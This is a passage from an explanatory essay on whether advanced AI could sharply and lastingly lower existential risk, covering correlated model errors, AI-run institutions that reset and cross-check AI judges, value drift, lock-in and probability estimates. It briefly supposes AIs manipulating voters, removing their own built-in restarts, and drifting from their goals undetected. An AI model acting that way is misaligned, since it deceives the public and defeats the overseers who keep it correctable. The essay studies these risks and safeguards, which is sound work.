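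Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

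A unanimous vote can even be a warning sign. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, except in one case in ten, where shared bad evidence makes them wrong 90% of the time. When all nine agree, they are wrong 24% of the time. If a reliable checker can review about a quarter of the cases, checking the closest votes first leaves an error rate of 10.0%, while checking the unanimous ones first leaves 6.7%. An institution that reviewed only disputed decisions would miss the mistakes that all its judges shared.

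These studies tested existing models or made-up votes, and an institution with centuries to prepare could do much better. It could build a second kind of judge on different principles and act only if both kinds agreed. If each kind had blind spots in 0.1% of cases and the institution faced one crucial decision per century, the two kinds could share at most a tenth of their blind spots for the risk to stay within 0.01% per century. That seems achievable but would be hard to confirm, since nobody can list the blind spots both kinds share.

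### Learning without drifting

People's values change as they age, go hungry, face social pressure or hear new arguments. Designers could probably make AI immune to the first three, but any useful AI has to learn. If an AI's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, like a file it consults, error correction can preserve them whatever it learns. If they are spread among its habits and beliefs, as human values seem to be, learning new facts could change them.

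The meaning of a goal can also change when the world does. Suppose the founders told the institution to preserve democracy with one vote per person. If people could later copy themselves onto computers, somebody who made a million copies might claim a million votes. The original judges would have to decide whether a copy is a person, which would require learning a lot about a world they had never seen.

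Finnveden and his co-authors suggest ways to tell whether learning has corrupted a judge. The institution could give several fresh copies the same facts in different orders and treat different conclusions as a bad sign. It could also describe an experienced judge's decision to an inexperienced copy and see whether the copy objects.

But an objection from a restarted judge doesn't prove that the experienced judge has drifted. A judge from 1825, restarted today, might be horrified to hear that doctors cut the hearts out of dead people and put them into living ones, until somebody explained transplant surgery. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible, so the inexperienced judges would need a high bar for objecting. The bar must be high enough to let the institution learn but low enough to catch real drift.

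An institution could avoid the problem by refusing to consider troubling questions. It could ban some kinds of philosophy, or stop technological change so that its original judges would always understand the world. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that an institution could keep its purpose for a million years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could do without most learning. They accept that a society that stopped progress too early might not leave Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable in a billion years or so.

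Stagnation would also do serious harm much sooner. If the institution stopped progress before people had good defences against natural disasters, the remaining natural risk alone would use up the whole risk allowance. A permanent ban on moral and scientific progress might itself be an existential catastrophe.

As a compromise, founders could protect an institution from all changes except those made in a few ways they approve of, such as democratic votes or careful moral reflection. But an AI could then change the institution by manipulating voters. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that their methods for stopping drift would also stop changes that people would welcome. If moral truths exist and careful thinkers tend to discover them, institutions that allowed open reflection might all end up with similar goals, whatever their founders wanted.

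### The ethics of resetting minds

Resetting a human mind every month would be monstrous, since it would wipe out everything the person had learned and become. If AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, resetting them might also be wrong. Finnveden and his co-authors raise this problem but don't try to solve it. They think people may be able to design AI that resets don't harm.

If an institution reset a trillion AI systems every month for a million years, it would carry out about 12 billion billion resets. If each reset had even a one-in-a-million chance of being as bad as a human death, the expected harm would equal 12 trillion deaths. The institution could reduce the harm by resetting only a few important judges, or by storing what each system had learned instead of deleting it.

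If ethical founders refuse to use resets and others don't, the most durable institutions may belong to the people with the fewest scruples.

### Holding off everyone else

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already dominates the world. How someone might gain such power and why that would be dangerous are important questions, but this section asks only whether they could keep it. Finnveden and his co-authors think this part is solid too, because the institution could keep copies of everything it needed around the world, run on energy sources that don't depend on sunlight, and control far more AI systems than any opponent.

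In the extreme case, an AI-run institution could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of at least six per decade. At that rate, watching everyone would cost about 3% of the world's 2022 output within 30 years.

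The authors think much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into space to start one. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack. Ordinary AI might also fail to understand what a much more capable AI was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own.

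"AGI and Lock-in" lists some threats to an institution's stability that no preparation on Earth could rule out. Alien civilisations could be stronger at first contact, usable resources will eventually run out, and unexpected physical events might affect the whole universe. Aliens aside, the paper concludes that a society that stays stable for a trillion years is probably possible. These threats hardly matter for the first million years.

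### Rivalry and rot

Some people who rely on lock-in admit that the case for it is thin. Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in raises the stakes, but he thinks most of his argument holds without it, because people would still have only one chance to shape the transition to a world that humans no longer run.

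Karnofsky thinks technology could plausibly remove ageing, disorder and natural disasters as causes of change, but is less sure about competition between societies. A government with perfect control at home could still lose a war. Competition might end if one power took over, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* similarly lists a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. Without at least one of these, competition could push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as Assadi thinks happened with the rise of agriculture.

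The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Hanson also doubts that one AI project would improve fast enough to take over the world, and expects that any power that did would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

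Hanson adds that software "consistently rots", and he explains why in *Will World Government Rot?* As programmers adapt large programs to new machines and new customers, their changes tangle together parts that used to be separate. Further changes become so expensive that people eventually discard the program and start again. Legal systems become more tangled in the same way, older companies grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. If world government is like an old company, it may decay with no competitor to replace it.

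Resets answer part of this objection. A stored program doesn't rot if nobody changes it, and people still play 1980s video games on software that imitates the old machines. But those games can't do anything new. An institution's original judges would be similarly fixed, while the rest of it would have to keep adapting to a changing world, which is how Hanson thinks rot begins. The institution could sometimes rebuild its working parts from scratch and have the original judges check the result, but each rebuild could introduce mistakes. Hanson's examples also come from organisations that never had staff they could copy and reset, so they make rot seem more likely but don't show that it is inevitable.

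### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could add these tools gradually, using each period of security to prepare for a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, and in the Forethought essay that introduces the term, he suggests that the process may have begun long ago. America's founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States were first to build superintelligence and then created AI-run institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the distant future even though they had no technology for making their influence permanent.

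Escape velocity doesn't by itself provide existential security. Suppose the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage lasts twice as long as the one before. Suppose also that the institution has a 10% chance of failing in each stage, and that a failure would be an existential catastrophe. The risk per century falls as the stages get longer, but it takes about 164,000 years to reach 0.01%, and the institution has only a 23% chance of lasting that long. If the chance of failure also halves with each stage, the risk reaches 0.01% after about 1,300 years, and the institution has an 81% chance of never failing. The founders would therefore have to make each stage safer as well as longer.

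Karnofsky notes that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society could close itself at any point and might then never reopen. If an open society had a 1% chance per century of locking in its values permanently, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years and would almost certainly do so within 100,000. A society that wants to stay open for that long may therefore need a permanent rule against locking in anything else.

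### Preserving bad values

The tools that keep an institution faithful to its goal work whether the goal is good or bad. Error correction preserves a tyrant's orders as reliably as a bill of rights, and fresh copies of a cruel judge will keep giving cruel rulings. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Such a regime would never have had a successor like Khrushchev to reverse some of Stalin's policies. Caplan warned on Econlib in 2005 that the greatest technological danger was anything that helped totalitarian states solve the problem of succession, which copying the leader would do.

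Even a goal that isn't cruel can be disastrous. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a highly effective world government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent any rival from emerging while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Hanson had earlier worried that a world government might decay, but a competent one could be worse if its goal is bad.

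Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts that error correction works and looks for ways to weaken it. Designers could add random errors to an AI's parameters, force it to restart periodically, or build it to stop working after a certain date. But random errors would make the AI worse at everything, and an AI that could alter its own design might remove the restarts. People who wanted a permanent tyranny wouldn't include such features, so chip makers or regulators would have to require them in advance. That requirement would also weaken institutions that people wanted to keep.

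Founders who doubted their own wisdom could make the institution expire unless people renewed it. Suppose they required a vote every 50 years, and each time there was a 0.1% chance that people would let it lapse by mistake and suffer a catastrophe. The risk would be about 0.2% per century, 20 times too high. To meet the standard of 0.01% per century, there could be no more than one disastrous lapse in 20,000 votes. Even at that rate, about one would be expected over a million years.

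## How likely is a sharp and lasting fall in risk?

Carl Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state in which existential risk is close to zero, even though it seems unrealistic to expect an institution to have no more than one disastrous lapse in 20,000 votes. Others give much lower figures, and some think nobody should put a number on it.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, gives a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign superintelligence, space settlement or a development nobody has foreseen. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement, but was confident that 0.5% was too low and more open to the idea that 10% was too low as well.

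In a 2023 analysis for Rethink Priorities, David Bernard concludes that it is reasonable to give the AI version of the time of perils hypothesis a low credence (degree of belief). He adds that anyone who relies on this version alone must be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. But Bernard is assessing more claims than Shulman, including that the future will be enormous and good, and that ethics requires us to count all of it. Somebody could agree with Shulman that risk will probably fall and still agree with Bernard that all these claims together are improbable.

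Recent surveys cover the danger but not what follows it. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people who attended a summit on existential security in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. These estimates limit how likely lasting safety can be. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 25%, Shulman's 50% chance of lasting safety requires a two-in-three chance for a civilisation that survives the century. If it is 34%, the required chance is about three in four.

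The organisers acknowledge that most people at the summit had already concluded that the risk was serious, and one critic estimated that their circles represent perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which included superforecasters, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Some of those surveyed in 2026 didn't consider a loss of human power a catastrophe if human values survived it.

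None of these numbers comes from a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues what its title says, but accepts that concrete evidence may arrive too late to be useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured even how much danger a month of safety research removes. The estimates are still worth comparing, because the ways people reached them show which assumptions matter.

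### Multiplying eighteen premises

Bernard divides the argument into 18 premises. Six say that risk is high now, five that the future will be big and good, and two concern ethics. The remaining five describe how AI would lower the risk:

1. Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
2. Aligned AI also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI.
3. Aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely.
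4. No bad actors ever control AI that follows its developers' intentions.
5. No unknown danger destroys humanity before people or their AI systems have a strategy for dealing with it.

Bernard raises doubts about each. To make AI safe, developers might have to limit its abilities, leaving it too weak to deal with other dangers. People might have to give up freedoms they value in return for protection from misaligned AI. And if technological progress has no limit, there may always be another unknown danger ahead. AI could also make people richer without making them safer, or help them through this time of perils only for another to follow.

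If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold is $0.5^{18}$, or 0.00038%. Raising each to 75% gives 0.56%. Bernard offers this only as an illustration, and warns that it is open to the "multiple stage fallacy", in which people make a claim look improbable by dividing it into many steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities.

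One problem is that many of the premises affect how much a long future would be worth, not whether risk will fall. These include the premises about animal welfare, the treatment of digital minds and the ethics of future lives. Multiplying the chances of the five listed premises gives about 3% if each is 50%, and 24% if each is 75%.

Some of the other premises, if true, make a safe future less likely. For example, Bernard includes the claim that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, because otherwise AI wouldn't be very dangerous now. If that claim is false, there is less reason to think that present risk is high, as the time of perils hypothesis requires, but a safe future becomes more likely.

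The premises are also correlated. Bernard notes that an AI able to solve the other risks would be more likely to stop misaligned AI too. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is favourable, so that each of the five premises has a 90% chance of holding, and an even chance that it is unfavourable, so that each has a 10% chance. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is

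$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 30\%$$

This is nearly ten times the figure for independent premises. The 90% and 10% are made up, but anyone who thinks the premises tend to be true or false together should expect a similar effect.

Two of the premises are stricter than they need to be. A bad actor could control an aligned AI for a while without destroying anything if other systems were strong enough to stop that AI, and an AI that drifted from its goals would do little harm if others noticed and replaced it. Low risk requires such failures to be rare and recoverable, which is easier than preventing them forever.

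Finally, there may be other ways to reach safety. Bernard mentions space settlement and advanced technologies that don't depend on AI. If the AI route had a 30% chance of success and two other independent routes had 10% each, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 43%.

Listing the ways to survive tends to produce optimism before anyone looks at the evidence, just as listing conditions that must all hold tends to produce pessimism. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses the classification to roughly estimate the chance that it won't. For example, if any one of four independent safeguards would be enough for survival, and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance of survival would be 94%. The correction for both kinds of list is to estimate how likely each condition is to hold if the earlier ones held, or how likely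 each safeguard is to work if the earlier ones failed.

With that correction, we think Bernard's figures are far too low as estimates of the chance that risk will fall. But it is hard to get from 30% to Shulman's 50%, because three of the five premises have to hold for a very long time, and the evidence on correlated errors and drifting institutions gives no assurance that they will.

### Why a modest chance could be enough

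Shulman's main reply to pessimists, which doesn't depend on the 50%, is that even a modest chance of reaching a safe, stable state makes humanity's expected future very long. Anyone who argues that the expected future is short therefore has to be more than 99% sure that civilisation will never reach such a state.

Somebody unsure which estimate of extinction risk is right should average the chances of survival that the estimates imply. *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% a year the chance is 37%. If the two rates are equally credible, the average chance of survival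 is about 18%. Averaging the rates first gives only 0.4%, because it wrongly treats doubt about which rate is right as if humanity faced a middling rate every year.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that post-peril risk will be one in a million per century and a 90% chance that it will be 1%. Civilisation would last a million centuries on average if the risk were one in a million, and a hundred if it were 1%. The expected length of the future is therefore

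$$0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100{,}090 \text{ centuries}$$

or about 10 million years, and 99.9% of it comes from the safe case. If people were certain of the safe case, the expected future would be only ten times longer. If they used the average risk of 0.9% per century, they would expect just 111 centuries.

The table shows the same example over time. In the world with a 1% risk, almost every civilisation dies out within a thousand centuries, so any civilisation that survives that long is almost certainly in the safe world.

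| Centuries after the perils | Chance that humanity has survived | Chance that the risk is one in a million, if humanity has survived |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 43% | 23% |
| 500 | 11% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.96% |

Martin Weitzman, whom Shulman cites, found a similar result in economics. If people are unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest plausible one dominates over long periods. Economists have since disagreed about how to apply this to money, but the version about survival needs only the ordinary rules of probability.

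One objection is that the conclusion rests almost entirely on one uncertain scenario. If the 10% is a guess, then so is the 100,000 centuries. The result also depends heavily on how low the risk is in the safe case. Cutting the credence from 10% to 1% shortens the expected future tenfold, but raising the safe level of risk from one in a million to 0.01% shortens it about a hundredfold. The argument also sets no limit on how optimistic the scenarios can be. Including a further 1% chance that risk falls to one in a billion per century adds 10 million centuries, a hundred times the previous total, so the answer depends almost entirely on the most optimistic scenario included.

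Philosophers call a theory of choice fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to a smaller good that is certain. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad was undecided about fanaticism and said it is hard to find a theory of choice that avoids it. One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be, but if a world with 10 billion people were already halfway to that limit, adding more happy people, however many, could never add more value than the first 10 billion did.

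A one-in-ten chance of lasting safety isn't tiny, and *Extinction risk and longtermism* concludes that its argument doesn't need tiny probabilities. That seems right for humanity as a whole or for a large government, but it isn't right for one person or charity. If a project lowers this century's existential risk by one in a billion, and there is a 10% chance of lasting safety afterwards, the chance that the project secures a very long future is one in ten billion. Its expected value would still be about 0.0001 centuries, or nearly four extra days for all of humanity. Whether that justifies funding it depends on whether people should act on one-in-ten-billion chances.

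The averaging argument is therefore a strong reply to the claim that humanity's expected future must be short, but it isn't evidence that AI will end the time of perils. Someone who gives lasting safety a 10% chance can accept every step of the calculation and still think the perils will probably continue.

### Would AI be capable enough?

Bernard's list begins with the assumption that aligned AI will be powerful enough to solve the other risks. Thorstad left AI aside in *High risk, low reward*, but discussed this assumption in the podcast interview. He says defenders of the hypothesis need risk to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 and stay that low for about a billion years. The most popular argument attributes enormous powers to AI, and Thorstad thinks only a story about a singularity could explain where those powers come from.

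According to the singularity hypothesis, AI that can improve itself will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and Thorstad finds the best-known defences of it thin.

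Good ideas also become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks limit the gains from speeding up only part of a process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Transistors are also nearing physical limits, since the best are only about ten atoms wide. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance.

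These are good reasons to doubt that AI's intelligence will grow rapidly without limit, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI could lower existential risk. The bottleneck example still allows a tenfold speed-up, which in research would fit a century of progress into a decade. Linear gains can also matter a great deal, as they did in making chess programs better than every human player.

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and progress in 2026 has made this much easier to accept. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on near-term questions, beat experienced researchers at reducing measurable alignment failures, and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models are becoming superhuman in many ways, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. These results don't show that growth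 will keep accelerating far beyond human level, and AI remains much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing than at work it can check.

Much of the hopeful case requires only large numbers of AIs with roughly human ability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think these would be enough to run an institution that kept its purpose for millions of years, since it would rely on copying, resetting and cross-checking its AI staff rather than on their brilliance. Building air filters and food factories would take cheap labour and competent engineering more than genius. An AI enforcing a treaty would need, above all, to be trustworthy.

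Thorstad's doubts are a stronger objection to the idea that one project could quickly become powerful enough to dominate the world. As Thorstad points out, slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and everyone else time to respond. If Thorstad is right, it is also less likely that AI could foresee dangers that human experts would miss, or stop a supervolcano from erupting.

Slow progress would also lengthen the time of perils. The median respondent in the February 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI will be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. When researchers surveyed 2,778 AI experts in 2023, the middle half of their forecasts for full automation ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. At Ord's estimated risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving two more centuries and a 40% chance of surviving five. If AI developed so slowly that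 it added no danger of its own, those chances would be about 83% and 63%, so the delay would be less dangerous, though still risky.

Thorstad himself thinks existential risk today is much lower than pessimists believe. If he is right, we should not expect a steep fall in risk, and AI could do less good than its supporters hope without leaving humanity in great danger.

### What each route could deliver

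Even several successes together might not be enough. Suppose the risk from unaligned AI fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 per century, layered defences cut the risk from engineered pandemics to 1 in 1,300, and treaties and food factories cut the nuclear risk tenfold. On Ord's figures, the total risk would fall only from about 17% to between 5 and 6%. Nearly all of the remainder would come from his two broad categories, unforeseen dangers and other dangers from human activity, which air filters and nuclear treaties would do little to reduce.

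To bring the risk close to 0.01%, humanity would also need protection against dangers nobody has identified yet. AI police might provide it by stopping dangerous projects of every kind, a dominant power might impose it, or technological maturity might leave few new dangers to discover. The success of these routes is also the hardest to predict.

The table compares the routes individually. A fall in total existential risk counts as small if it is less than tenfold and large otherwise.

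| Route to lower risk | What it needs | Fall in total risk if it works | How long the fall would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger from AI passes | Each generation of AI must be much safer than the last, including against failures nobody can measure yet | Small, from about 17% to 9% | Permanent, if AI stays aligned |
| Aligned AI polices rogue AI and other threats | Aligned systems must hold most resources, spot threats early and not fail together | Small if it stops only rogue AI and known weapons, large if it stops dangerous projects of every kind | As long as the defenders stay aligned |
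| Physical defences against pandemics, nuclear winter and natural disasters | People must build them before the weapons spread, and no attack may get past every layer | Small, because other dangers remain | Very long, with maintenance |
| Faster progress and greater wealth | Safety must grow faster than danger, and mature technology must favour protection | Large, though risk could rise instead | Permanent, if few dangerous inventions remain |
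| AI-enforced treaties | Rivals must be able to check that the enforcer is loyal to the treaty | Small, even if the treaties also cover pathogens and AI | As long as the treaties hold |
| One dominant power | It must gain control without a catastrophic war, and then govern well | Large for extinction, but the power itself could be the catastrophe | Possibly permanent, for better or worse |
| AI makes people wiser | People must believe warnings, act on them and choose measures that work | Small, or large if most danger comes from rivalry | Temporary, unless people use it to build lasting protection |
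| AI-run institutions that keep their purpose | Their AI staff must be faithful and their judges must not share blind spots | None directly, since they preserve whatever level of safety exists | Potentially millions of years |
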